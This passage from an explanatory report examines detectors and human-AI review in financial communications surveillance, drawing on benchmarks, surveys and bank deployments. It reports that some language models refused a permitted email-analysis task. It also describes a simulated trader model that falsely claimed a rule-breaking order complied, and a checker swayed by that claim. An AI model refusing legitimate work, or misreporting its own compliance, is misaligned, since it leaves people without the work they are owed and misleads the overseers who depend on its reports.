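score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the message has a given feature and 0 if not. Each w is that feature's weight, learned in training, and b is a starting value, usually negative because most messages are harmless. Suppose b is −4, and the weights are 2 for "between us", 1 for "deal" and 1.5 for "prices" followed by a weekday. The trader's message, "Keep this between us, the deal prices Thursday", totals 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. It becomes an alert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

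A detector's scores tend to be too high to read as probabilities, because training sets usually contain a much larger share of relevant messages than a firm's real traffic does. A message that scores 0.62 will usually have less than a 62% chance of being relevant.

Classifiers need labelled examples of relevant messages, which are scarce. If 0.02% of messages are relevant, a firm would have to read 2.5 million random messages, on average, to find 500 relevant ones. Firms are therefore likely to train on past alerts. If those alerts came from a word list, they will include few examples of misconduct that doesn't use the listed words. Global Relay, a vendor of archiving and surveillance software, warns that classifiers depend heavily on well-chosen training data and can perform poorly on new or rare behaviour.

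A classifier also cannot be more accurate than its labels are consistent, as *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) points out in its study of government records. If reviewers disagree about whether "let's talk offline" is suspicious, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce the disagreement.

Changing a trained classifier's threshold takes seconds, but covering a new kind of misconduct requires new labelled examples, retraining and testing. The reviewer gets a score and sometimes the words that raised it most, which is usually less helpful than the matching phrase from a keyword search.

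### Language models

A firm gives a language model the policy, the conversation and instructions on how to answer. The model can return a decision, the policy clause it relied on and a short explanation. This produces a shortlist of messages with references to the policy. Capco's *Surveillance Newsletter* (2026) recommends this method for closer review of employees who have committed several breaches or are already under investigation. Capco, a consultancy, develops such tools and so has a commercial interest in them.

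Language models can recognise paraphrases, hints and unfinished sentences that a word list would miss. They can also connect the parts of a promise split across two messages, if the firm supplies both. They cannot use facts outside the material they receive, such as whether a trader's deal was already public.

The wording of the model's instructions works as a threshold. "Flag anything that could suggest a breach" will produce more alerts than "flag only clear breaches". A firm can also ask the model for a rating from 1 to 5 and choose a cut-off. Changing the instructions requires no model training, but it can have unexpected effects. *ReguSim* reworded and reordered its instructions without changing the task. One version lowered F1 by 3.4 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8.1 points for Claude Fable, while another raised Claude Fable's F1 by 1.9 points. A firm should therefore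 retest after every edit, even one that looks cosmetic.

A model may also refuse the task. *Scout* (2025) used language models to analyse the emails of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and found that Meta's Llama models often treated the task as unethical or as an invasion of privacy. The project switched to Hermes 3, a model less likely to refuse. A firm should log each refusal as a message that still needs review, because software that treats a refusal as "no breach found" will pass unchecked messages.

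The explanations are easy to read, but they can contradict the model's own decision. In one of ReguSim's earlier simulations, a model acting as a trader wrote that a 15.4% price rise exceeded the market's 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Reviewers should check the quoted message against the policy clause rather than rely on a confident explanation.

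### The numbers for an invented firm

In this invented example, a firm's staff send 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 200 are relevant. Reviewers spend two minutes on each alert and recognise 80% of the relevant alerts.

| Detector | Alerts | Relevant alerts | Precision | Recall, detector alone | Recall, detector and reviewers | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 50,000 | 120 | 0.24% | 60% | 48% | 1,667 |
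| Classifier | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 75% | 60% | 333 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 45% | 36% | 67 |
| Same classifier, lower threshold | 40,000 | 180 | 0.45% | 90% | 72% | 1,333 |

The word list catches 120 of the 200 relevant messages, and reviewers recognise and escalate 96 of those. Reading its alerts takes about 11 full-time reviewers, each working 150 hours a month. With the classifier at its original threshold, about two reviewers escalate 120 relevant messages. The word list therefore requires about 17 hours of review per relevant message escalated, compared with just under 3 for the classifier.

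These figures assume a good classifier, and a poorly trained one could do worse than the word list. They also assume that reviewers are equally alert in both queues, although only about one in 417 alerts from the word list is relevant, compared with one in 67 from the classifier.

Many firms would hesitate to switch the word list off. One surveillance head quoted in 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), a survey of banks, thought that firms were "probably using a bit of both" because they were not yet comfortable relying on either. Whether using both is worthwhile depends on how much their results overlap. If 110 of the relevant messages appear in both queues, adding the word list to the classifier brings in 10 more relevant messages and at least 40,000 more alerts. It might be better to keep only the phrases that found those 10.

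Detectors can also run in sequence, with a language model screening only the alerts from the word list. The model can remove false alerts, but it never receives the 80 relevant messages that the list missed, so recall for the two detectors together cannot exceed 60%, however good the model is.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more relevant messages, but each additional one takes more review time to find. Going from the higher threshold to the original one adds 8,000 alerts and 48 escalated messages, or about 6 hours of review per escalated message. Going from the original to the lower threshold adds 30,000 alerts but only 24 escalated messages, or about 42 hours each.

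The firm has to decide whether finding one more relevant message justifies 42 hours of review. It might for bankers working on confidential mergers, where a single leak can do serious harm, but not for staff with no clients and no access to inside information. The firm can set a different threshold for each group, as FINRA lets it sample some departments more heavily than others.

A low count of false alerts does not show that a detector works well, because it may also be missing relevant messages. Raising the threshold cuts the invented firm's false alerts from 9,850 to 1,910, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as an 81% reduction, but the reviewers also lose 60 relevant alerts a month. High accuracy is also weak evidence because misconduct is so rare, often less than 0.01% of messages according to the vendor Theta Lake in RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection*.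 At that rate, a detector that flagged nothing would be highly accurate and raise no false alerts. Any claim about fewer false alerts therefore needs a recall figure from the same messages at the same threshold, which requires reading some of the messages the detector did not flag.

Too many false alerts can also cause trouble with regulators. In September 2025 the CFTC fined a large European bank $5 million over its surveillance of trades, not messages. Capco lists excessive unproductive alerts among the failings, along with gaps in data storage and the bank's delay in finding and correcting the problems.

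### What firms report about false alerts

Firms report that most of their alerts are false. The clearest figures come from A-Team Insight's *AI and the Operational Reality of e-Comms Surveillance*, which summarises interviews with senior staff at 16 firms. They consistently put false alerts above 90% of the total, and some said 99%. Typically, less than 1% of messages raised an alert. One global institution screened about 5.5 million messages a day and flagged 0.1% of them, or about 5,500. The invented firm's word list flags 5% of messages, more than is typical at these firms, while its classifier flags 1%.

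Firms usually call this figure the "false positive rate", but statisticians use the same term for the share of harmless messages that a detector flags. The invented classifier's rate is 98.5% by the firms' definition and about 1% by the statisticians' definition. A firm comparing two vendors should ask which definition each one uses.

One of the 16 firms cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. A-Team Insight does not report how many relevant alerts the firm lost. If 1% of the original alerts were relevant, the remaining 16,000 could include all 9,000 of those or almost none.

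Other surveys measure opinion or frequency. In the 1LoD survey, 52% of respondents rated the volume of false alerts a high challenge and another 41% a medium one, but the question covered surveillance of trades and calls as well as written messages. MirrorWeb surveyed 200 senior compliance staff about mobile messages in 2025, and 27% reported false alerts at least once a day. ThinkAdvisor's *4 issues hurting mobile comms compliance* (2025) reports that 78% had them at least weekly. Neither figure shows what share of alerts were false, because a team with one false alert among two a day would give the same answer as a team with 900 among 1,000.

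None of these surveys is independent of the industry's vendors. Saifr, which sells surveillance software, commissioned the interviews with the 16 firms, and another vendor co-sponsored a version of 1LoD's report. The consultants Parry, Lappage and Jellil (2025) surveyed 43 institutions for their *Communications Surveillance Benchmarking Report*, which they wrote with the vendor NICE Actimize. Vendors benefit when existing tools look bad. Still, the surveys rely on firms' own accounts and broadly agree, so it is reasonable to believe that most alerts are false. They are much weaker evidence that newer tools solve the problem. Some of 1LoD's respondents found that better technology increased their workload because it detected more possible issues.

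### What current tests measure

Of the two tests introduced earlier, *ReguSim* (first released in August 2026 and updated with runs from late September) uses simulated market records, and *FinGuard* (released in May) uses exchanges between people and AI systems. Neither measures surveillance of staff messages, but both are useful for seeing how detectors fail.

ReguSim covers five kinds of market manipulation, including spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders. Each of the 900 targets is one marked record, which the model sees with up to four records on either side. Half of the targets belong to a manipulation scheme. The results, averaged over the test's categories, were:

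| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

Logistic regression beat every language model tested. It had an advantage because the researchers trained it on 900 labelled examples and gave the language models none. It also worked from 17 numerical features, which suit trading records better than chat. Even so, a simple classifier may match or beat a language model when a firm has good labels for a well-defined problem.

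Precision depends on the share of messages that are relevant, so the test's precision figures would not hold at a real firm, where relevant messages are rare. The averages imply that Kimi wrongly flagged about 62% of the harmless records and Claude Fable about 25%. At those rates, the invented firm would receive roughly 620,000 alerts a month from Kimi and 250,000 from Claude Fable, and less than 0.1% of them would be relevant. Real messages might produce fewer false alerts, because some of the test's harmless records were sent during manipulative trading and are unusually hard to judge.

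The language models also relied on clues that a real case might not contain. When the researchers gave neutral names to accounts whose original names hinted at a trader's role, F1 fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A firm could run a similar check by removing names and job titles from test messages and seeing whether the detector's decisions change.

*FinGuard*'s benchmark has 1,020 pairs of questions and answers in Chinese, labelled by three financial experts. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of labels, and they discarded 30 pairs they could not agree on. The project's own model achieved an F1 of 90.2% on questions and 85.4% on answers, compared with 74.3% and 64.1% for GPT-5.1. It did best on questions about data security (96.3%) and worst on those about corruption (82.1%), where the judgement depends more on intent and context. Staff surveillance often depends on intent too, so the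 corruption figure is probably more relevant to it.

In the project's test on unfamiliar policies, extra training based on 10 policy documents raised F1 from 68.4% to 93.6%. However, all 100 test questions were violations, so the model could not raise a false alert, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Because precision was fixed at 100%, the F1 scores mean that the model caught 52 of the 100 violations before the training and 88 afterwards.

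Work on real staff email is older or narrower. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) describes one company that checked whether employees were emailing data to their own addresses. Each week one analyst filtered roughly 10,000 emails by sensitive terms and read more than 1,000 of them in about two working days, or roughly a minute each. The paper describes the process as prone to misses and false alerts. This is a realistic picture of manual review, but insider trading and mis-selling are likely to be harder to detect than data leaks. Enron's emails are also real, but they are more than 20 years old and come from an energy company.

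### Languages

A detector can work well in English and fail in other languages. Suppose 20 of the invented firm's 200 relevant messages are in Korean, and the classifier catches 148 of the other 180 but only 2 of the Korean ones. Its overall recall is still 75%, but its recall in Korean is 10%. A firm should therefore measure recall separately for each language.

Banks are covering more languages. In the 1LoD surveys, the share covering five or fewer fell from 46% in 2024 to 26% in 2026, and 15% now cover more than 15. But the number of languages covered is weak evidence of how well the detectors work in them. Banks reported trouble with people who switch languages mid-conversation and with translations that lost the writer's intent. One bank's first attempt to monitor Hindi typed on English keyboards failed, and it needed a separate model. Some firms now use software to find languages that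 their staff write in but their detectors do not cover, which is a better starting point than guessing from office locations.

### Drift

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the messages change. This is called drift. It can happen when traders adopt new slang, the firm launches a product, or a regulator rewrites a rule. *FinGuard*, for example, expects its categories and tests to need updating as Chinese regulations change.

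Drift is hard to see in the alert queue. Suppose new slang reduces the invented classifier's recall from 75% to 60% while it still raises 10,000 alerts a month. The queue then contains 120 relevant alerts instead of 150, and precision falls from 1.5% to 1.2%. A supervisor could easily mistake this for a month with fewer relevant messages. Regular checks of messages that the detector did not flag are more likely to reveal the problem.

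A detector that uses a language model may also change if the vendor updates the model. A firm should find out whether it can stay on a fixed version, and should rerun its tests on the same messages before accepting a new one. In the 1LoD survey, 37% of respondents named validating complex language-based models as one of their biggest challenges in managing model risk.

### Shared errors when AI drafts and checks

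If a firm uses AI both to write messages and to check them, the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model drafts 10 client emails that each contain a prohibited promise. A detector that catches 75% of such promises, regardless of which model wrote them, would miss two or three. But if the model wrote the promises because it does not classify that wording as prohibited, using a copy of it as the detector could miss all 10.

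There is little direct evidence of how often related models make the same errors. *FinGuard* gives two examples of violations that three models from Alibaba's Qwen family all labelled safe. One was a request to weaken a risk control, with the reassurance that "We're not trying to bypass compliance". FinGuard's own model caught both despite being built on a Qwen model, so specialised training can remove some shared errors. The developers chose these examples to illustrate their model's strengths, so the examples do not show how common shared errors are.

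*ReguSim* comes closer to a real checking process. Four models judged 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had submitted as a simulated trader, half of which broke the simulation's trading rules or limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the same family as the trader model, wrongly accepted 17.5% of the bad orders, compared with 20.3% for Kimi, 11.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.2% for Claude Fable. These results give no clear sign that related models are worse at checking each other, but one related pair is too few to settle the question.

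The drafting model's explanation had a clearer effect, at least on Claude Fable. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the account's state, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and claim of compliance. Explicit instructions to check the order reduced that to 2, and Claude Fable rejected no good orders in these conditions. The effect on the other models was too uncertain to interpret. A firm that uses AI to check AI-written messages should therefore test the checker without the drafting model's explanation, give it specific points to verify, and use a different kind of detector, such as a word list, for claims that are always prohibited.

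## Deciding which alerts need a person

Once a detector has produced alerts, the firm has to decide which ones people read and which ones software can close. A person should read an alert when the review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. This favors human review when the reviewer can find out or judge something the software cannot, and automatic closure for repetitive alerts that the firm has tested well. Automatic closure usually closes some relevant alerts, so whether it improves surveillance depends on how the firm uses the time it saves.

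### Where a person changes the outcome

Unclear intent is the most familiar reason for human review. "Can we take this offline?" might introduce a conversation about a colleague's illness or about a client's secret order. A reviewer who knows the desk or can ask the sender's supervisor may be able to tell which, but without that context the reviewer has to guess from the same few lines as the software.

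Judging an alert can also require context outside the message. In the bond trader's case, either a reviewer or software could find out whether the deal was public by checking the firm's list of confidential deals. The need for such context therefore becomes a weaker reason for human review as firms connect their systems. It remains a strong reason when no system records the context, such as a desk's private nickname for a client.

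People may also notice new kinds of misconduct. If several brokers start sending elderly clients to the same accountant, a reviewer might wonder why, even though no policy mentions accountants and no past alert looks similar. But the reviewer will see the messages only if something flags them. A firm can make such discoveries more likely by sending people the alerts that least resemble those it has already reviewed.

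Software can find conflicting evidence more easily than it can resolve it. A trader might write "I'm staying out of this one" on a day when the trader's account bought the stock, or a word list might flag a message that a language model rates as harmless. Either conflict is a good reason to involve a person. Agreement between two detectors that a message is harmless is a weaker reason to skip review, because both may make the same mistake.

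Decisions that could harm an employee or lead to a report to a regulator need a person for a different reason. Even if software were as accurate as an investigator, an employee facing discipline should be able to explain the message to someone who can change the result. These decisions mostly arise at the second level, after escalation, so they do not by themselves require a person to read every first-level alert.

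Alerts triggered by newsletters and disclaimers are the clearest candidates for automatic closure. Suppose a research newsletter containing the word "guaranteed" reaches 3,000 employees and creates 3,000 alerts. Once a reviewer has checked one copy, reading the other 2,999 adds nothing, but the software should close only exact copies. If an employee forwards the newsletter to a client with "buy before Friday" typed at the top, the result is a new message that nobody has checked.

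### A routing rule

The firm can turn these judgements into a rule. Send an alert to a person if

p × r × H > C

where:

- p is the probability that the alert is relevant. The firm can estimate it by reading a random sample of similar alerts. A detector's raw score is usually too high to use directly.
- r is the probability that the reviewer recognises a relevant alert and escalates it.
- H is the harm that escalation would prevent, to clients, the market and the firm. It excludes harm that has already happened or that another control would stop anyway.
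- C is the cost of the review, including reading time and the cost of investigating harmless alerts that the reviewer escalates by mistake.

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each alert, or $2 per alert. The reviewer also wrongly escalates one in 200 harmless alerts, and each of those takes $400 of an investigator's time, adding another $2 per alert. C is therefore about $4. Suppose also that r is 80% and that catching a leak of inside information prevents $50,000 of harm.

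A person should read an alert when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of reading it. If reading an alert costs $4 (C) and reading a relevant one prevents an expected 0.8 × $50,000, or $40,000, of harm (r × H), the break-even probability of relevance is C ÷ (r × H), or 1 in 10,000. An alert about an unannounced merger has a 1% chance of being relevant, so reading it prevents an expected $400 of harm and a person should read it. A newsletter alert has a 1 in 200,000 chance, so reading it prevents an expected $0.20 of harm and software should close it.

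H is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the dollar figures above are invented, but both decisions would be the same if H were ten times higher or lower. A firm can often use a few broad bands of harm and debate exact values only for alerts near the break-even point.

The rule has to comply with the firm's legal duties. FINRA has not said whether software closing an alert counts as a review, so a cautious broker-dealer would have people check alerts on subjects it must review, such as customer complaints, even when the calculation supports closing them automatically.

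The rule also assumes that software would close the alert if no person read it. If the software would escalate it instead, adding a reviewer can cause relevant alerts to be dismissed by mistake. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates this effect for security alerts, assuming that an analyst recognises 90% of real attacks. When the analyst had time for only 12% of alerts, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks. When the analyst reviewed every alert, that fell to 88.5%, although the false-alarm rate also fell, from 12.6% to 0.7%. These figures come from a model, not from observing analysts, but the same reasoning applies to communications surveillance. If a certain kind of alert is nearly always relevant, a surveillance team could skip first-level review and send it straight to an investigator.

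If more alerts pass the rule than the reviewers can read, the firm should start with those that prevent the most expected harm per minute of review, and tell senior managers how many it left unread. Quietly raising the threshold until the team can clear the queue is dangerous. Bank of America was penalised in October 2026 over its anti-money-laundering controls, and Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank had recalibrated them for "case load reduction".

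### Learning to defer

The routing rule uses averages for whole categories of alert. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that makes the choice for each alert separately. One model estimates whether the alert is relevant and how likely that answer is to be right. Another, trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about this alert. In the simplest version, the system hands the alert to a reviewer if

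P(reviewer is right about this alert) > P(software is right about this alert)

and otherwise decides the alert itself. If several reviewers beat the software, the system chooses the one most likely to be right. When missing a relevant alert costs more than a false escalation, the models give the costlier mistake more weight in training.

An older method, rejection learning, sends a person every case in which the software has low confidence, regardless of whether the person would do better. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a chat that mixes Hindi and English. Rejection learning might send the chat to any free reviewer, including one who reads no Hindi and has a 55% chance of being right. Learning to defer would send it to a Hindi speaker with a 90% chance or, if none were available, leave the decision to the software.

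If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a system that chooses the best reviewer for each alert separately will send that analyst every alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that, when staff are limited, such an analyst should take only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. The system therefore has to assign a whole day's alerts together.

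Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested a method that does this on bank-account fraud. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They started with a public dataset of one million artificial account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications. The system then divided these alerts between a classifier and nine simulated analysts, each of whom could take only a fixed number. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. With the smaller of two alert volumes, the results were:

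| How the system assigned alerts | Cost of errors per 100 alerts (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 |
| Classifier decides all | 4.58 |
| Random split between classifier and analysts | 4.0 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| New method with joint assignment | 3.40 |

Adding people and assigning them alerts at random cut the cost by about 13% compared with the classifier alone, and the new assignment method cut it by another 15%. The new method beat the earlier one in five of six scenarios. The sixth, in which a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false rejection, was inconclusive, and the new method did no better there than random assignment. Communications surveillance may resemble that scenario, since missing insider trading usually costs far more than a wasted investigation. However, the method did help when there were more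 alerts and the costs were the same.

An earlier experiment gives a reason to start with a simpler method. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 fraud analysts with limited time. Every way of sharing the work between the model and the analysts had a lower cost than the model alone, which had a cost of 918. With a varied team, the best method was a simple one that automatically rejected the highest-scoring applications, gave the next ones to analysts at random until their time ran out, and accepted the rest. Its cost was roughly 750. Methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes had costs of about 765 to 790, and did better than the simple method only with certain teams whose mistakes followed simpler patterns.

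Both experiments used simulated analysts whose mistakes came from a formula. Real reviewers get tired, talk to each other and change their habits. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in instant payments, lists newer work that models analyst fatigue, but these models do not replace a trial with real reviewers.

Surveillance teams also rarely learn whether they were right to close an alert. If a reviewer closes an alert on a chat that did leak inside information, the firm's data will label the chat harmless, and a model trained on that data will learn to close alerts on similar chats. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process the firm wants to improve. A firm that wants to use learning to defer should first have experienced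 investigators re-read a random set of closed alerts. For most firms, routing by category and score is a more realistic first step.

### Automatic closure and its break-even point

Firms are drawn to closing alerts automatically because so few are escalated. The vendor Shield, citing 1LoD's 2026 survey, says institutions average about one million first-level alerts a year each, of which fewer than 0.02%, or under 200, go beyond initial review. In June 2026, Shield launched a tool that closes communications alerts without human review. Shield reports that the tool cut false alerts by 77.3% in customers' evaluations, but that percentage alone does not show how many relevant alerts the tool closed.

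To see why the missing number matters, suppose the invented firm from the previous section adds software that closes 8,000 of its classifier's 10,000 monthly alerts, including 15 of the 150 relevant ones.

| | Before automatic closure | After, with the same reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts people read | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Relevant alerts among them | 150 | 135 |
| Share of alerts that are relevant | 1.5% | 6.75% |
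| Relevant alerts escalated at 80% recognition | 120 | 108 |
| Recall, detector and reviewers together | 60% | 54% |
| Review hours at two minutes each | 333 | 67 |

If nothing else changes, the firm loses 12 relevant alerts a month and saves 267 hours. To escalate 120 again, reviewers must recognise 120 of the remaining 135, or 88.9%. In general:

required recognition rate = old recognition rate ÷ (1 − share of relevant alerts that software closes)

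If the software passes on 90% of the relevant alerts, reviewers must identify 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, of those to catch 80% overall. If the software closed more than 20% of the relevant alerts, even perfect reviewers could not reach 80%.

The example assumes good closure software. Raising the classifier's threshold also left 2,000 alerts, but only 90 of them were relevant, compared with 135 when the closure software was used. The software can do better only if it uses information the classifier lacks, such as the rest of the conversation. A firm whose closure software only reuses the classifier's score should expect closer to 90 relevant alerts.

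The reviewers might reach 88.9% without changing how they work, because people tend to recognise a higher share of relevant items when those items are less rare. The firm should not rely on that, and it has 267 hours it can use to raise the rate.

One option is to spend more time on each alert. The old budget of 333 hours would give each of the 2,000 alerts ten minutes instead of two, enough to look up the deal, check the client's trades and read the previous week's messages. This should help with alerts that reviewers miss for lack of context, but it will help less with those they miss because they don't know what misconduct looks like.

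The firm could also have a second person read every alert that the first closed. This would take at most 67 hours. The first reader would miss 27 of the 135 relevant alerts, so the second would need to catch 12 of those, or 44%. That looks achievable, though alerts that one reviewer misses are often hard for the next too.

A third option is to lower the classifier's threshold, which would not require reviewers to recognize more of the relevant alerts they see. At the lower setting, the classifier raises 40,000 alerts, of which 180 are relevant. If the software still closed 80% of all alerts and 10% of the relevant ones, reviewers would receive 8,000 alerts, including 162 relevant ones. If they recognized 80% of those, they would escalate about 130, compared with the original 120, and would need 267 hours instead of 333. But the added alerts have lower scores, and the software may be less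 accurate on them. At the same recognition rate, reviewers would still escalate at least 120 if the software closed no more than 30 of the 180 relevant alerts.

All three options depend on knowing that the software closes 10% of relevant alerts and not 30%. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) separates a model's ability to rank cases from its authority to decide them. In Deng's framework, software may decide a group of cases only while recent random checks show an acceptable error rate, and analysts decide all other cases. Deng also proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast conduct is changing. If a firm tested its closure software in January and traders then adopted new slang, the test is weaker evidence of the software's error rate in June.

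Checking automated decisions takes time from the same reviewers that automation is supposed to free. In one of Deng's tests on public financial data, with simulated checks and no assumed change over time, software decided 84.4% of cases, but people still had to review 24.1% of all cases because some automated decisions needed checking. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the workload. At the invented firm, sampling 400 of the 8,000 closed alerts would take about 13 of the saved hours, which is worthwhile to find out what the software misses.

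### What experiments on people and AI show

Adding a person to an AI system can make its decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in average performance using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

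Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software.

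Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same in a newer analysis that covers generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), so better models have not removed the problem.

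The update qualifies the 2024 analysis on two points. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show an effect. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

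Neither analysis tested communications surveillance. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A surveillance reviewer may be able to look up trades or question a supervisor, and has to find a few relevant alerts among many harmless ones. The negative average is therefore weak support for removing reviewers altogether, though it is a good reason not to assume that a human check always helps.

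A firm can apply the main finding by testing reviewers and software separately on each category of alert. If reviewers with access to trade records recognise 85% of relevant alerts about confidential deals and the software recognises 70%, reviewers should decide those alerts. If the software does better on alerts about missing risk warnings, letting a reviewer overrule it on every alert may cause the firm to miss more relevant alerts.

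### Four ways to divide the work

The UK's Mills Review offers a vocabulary for these choices. The FCA asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030, and published the result on July 6, 2026, as the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) records. According to Mondaq, the review describes five roles for people, in order of growing AI autonomy:

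1. operator, who calls on AI when needed;
2. collaborator, who plans and acts together with it;
3. consultant, who gives guidance while AI leads;
4. approver, who signs off key steps while AI acts;
5. observer, who monitors while AI executes.

TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the progression as going from performing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. The review is about services to consumers, so its roles apply to staff surveillance only by analogy. Those roles are not regulatory permissions, and the FCA has not yet decided which of the review's recommendations to adopt.

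The table applies the roles to the invented firm's 10,000 alerts. The hours for the last two designs assume, respectively, that people sample 400 closed alerts and that they spend one minute approving each case.

| Design | Closest Mills role | Hours of human review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every alert, with AI help on request | Operator | 333 | Reviewers spend most of their time on harmless alerts |
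| AI recommends and a person decides | Collaborator or consultant | Up to 333 | Reviewers may follow bad recommendations |
| AI closes some alerts and people sample them | Observer for closed alerts | 80 | Nobody reads most of the closed alerts |
| AI agents investigate and people approve | Approver | 167 | Approval can become a formality |

When AI makes a recommendation, the reviewer's role depends on how much work they do. A reviewer who questions the software and checks its sources is a collaborator, while one who only supplies a missing fact, such as whether a deal is public, is closer to a consultant.

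The approver design keeps a person's name on every decision, which appeals to firms worried about regulators. But its value depends on how long that person spends on each alert. At ten seconds per alert, one person could approve all 10,000 in about 28 hours, but would have little chance of noticing that an agent had left out an important message. Sampling closed alerts makes it clearer what people have not read, and leaves them more time for the difficult alerts.

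A firm can use different designs for different alerts. The invented firm could let software close alerts triggered by exact copies of newsletters, have agents collect trade records for alerts about confidential deals, and leave the decision on those alerts to a person. *AutoAnalysis* associates this kind of division with better results.

### What named firms do

Deutsche Bank provides the closest published example. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *AI layoff bubble*, interviewed two of its executives about dbSherpa, a system built on Google's Gemini models. When the bank's surveillance raises a trade alert, one agent collects trading records, market data and messages, and another drafts the commentary. A "critic" agent checks the draft before it reaches an analyst, and analysts handle escalation and closure. This is close to the approver role. The bank reports 25% fewer false positives,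 but this is its own figure and does not measure missed misconduct.

Deutsche Bank plans to use AI agents to monitor traders' and salespeople's messages for problems such as forwarding confidential information to a personal email address, according to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*. Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* reported in February 2026 that Goldman Sachs is also looking at agents for trading surveillance.

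More examples come from anti-money-laundering work, where analysts review alerts about customers' payments. Chartis Research found that over 20% of banks had AI fully in operation for monitoring transactions, but it is unclear from this figure whether the AI closes alerts or only ranks them. FINRA found that US broker-dealers mostly use generative AI to summarise and extract information, which suggests that few let it decide which alerts need a person.

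Some banks keep people in charge of every case. Amalgamated Bank in the US is deploying an agent from the technology company FIS that investigates alerts, but an analyst must confirm each case before it can be closed. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that the bank projects a cut of more than 90% in first-level review time. If an analyst's time on an alert falls from ten minutes to less than one, the bank will need evidence that the analyst still catches the agent's mistakes. Hans-Georg Beyer, former compliance chief at Germany's Commerzbank, says the team there still makes all judgements, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*.

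At the financial technology firm Revolut, AI handles high-volume, simpler screening, and investigators take only higher-risk cases. Revolut executive Cetin Duransoy says the AI now performs significantly better than human reviewers (PYMNTS, *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*). The comparison is the company's own, but if it is right, the meta-analyses support keeping people away from the cases the AI handles better.

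Starling Bank in the UK uses an AI agent that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that the bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff approve them, observe them or do something in between.

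## Reviewing an alert without missing what matters

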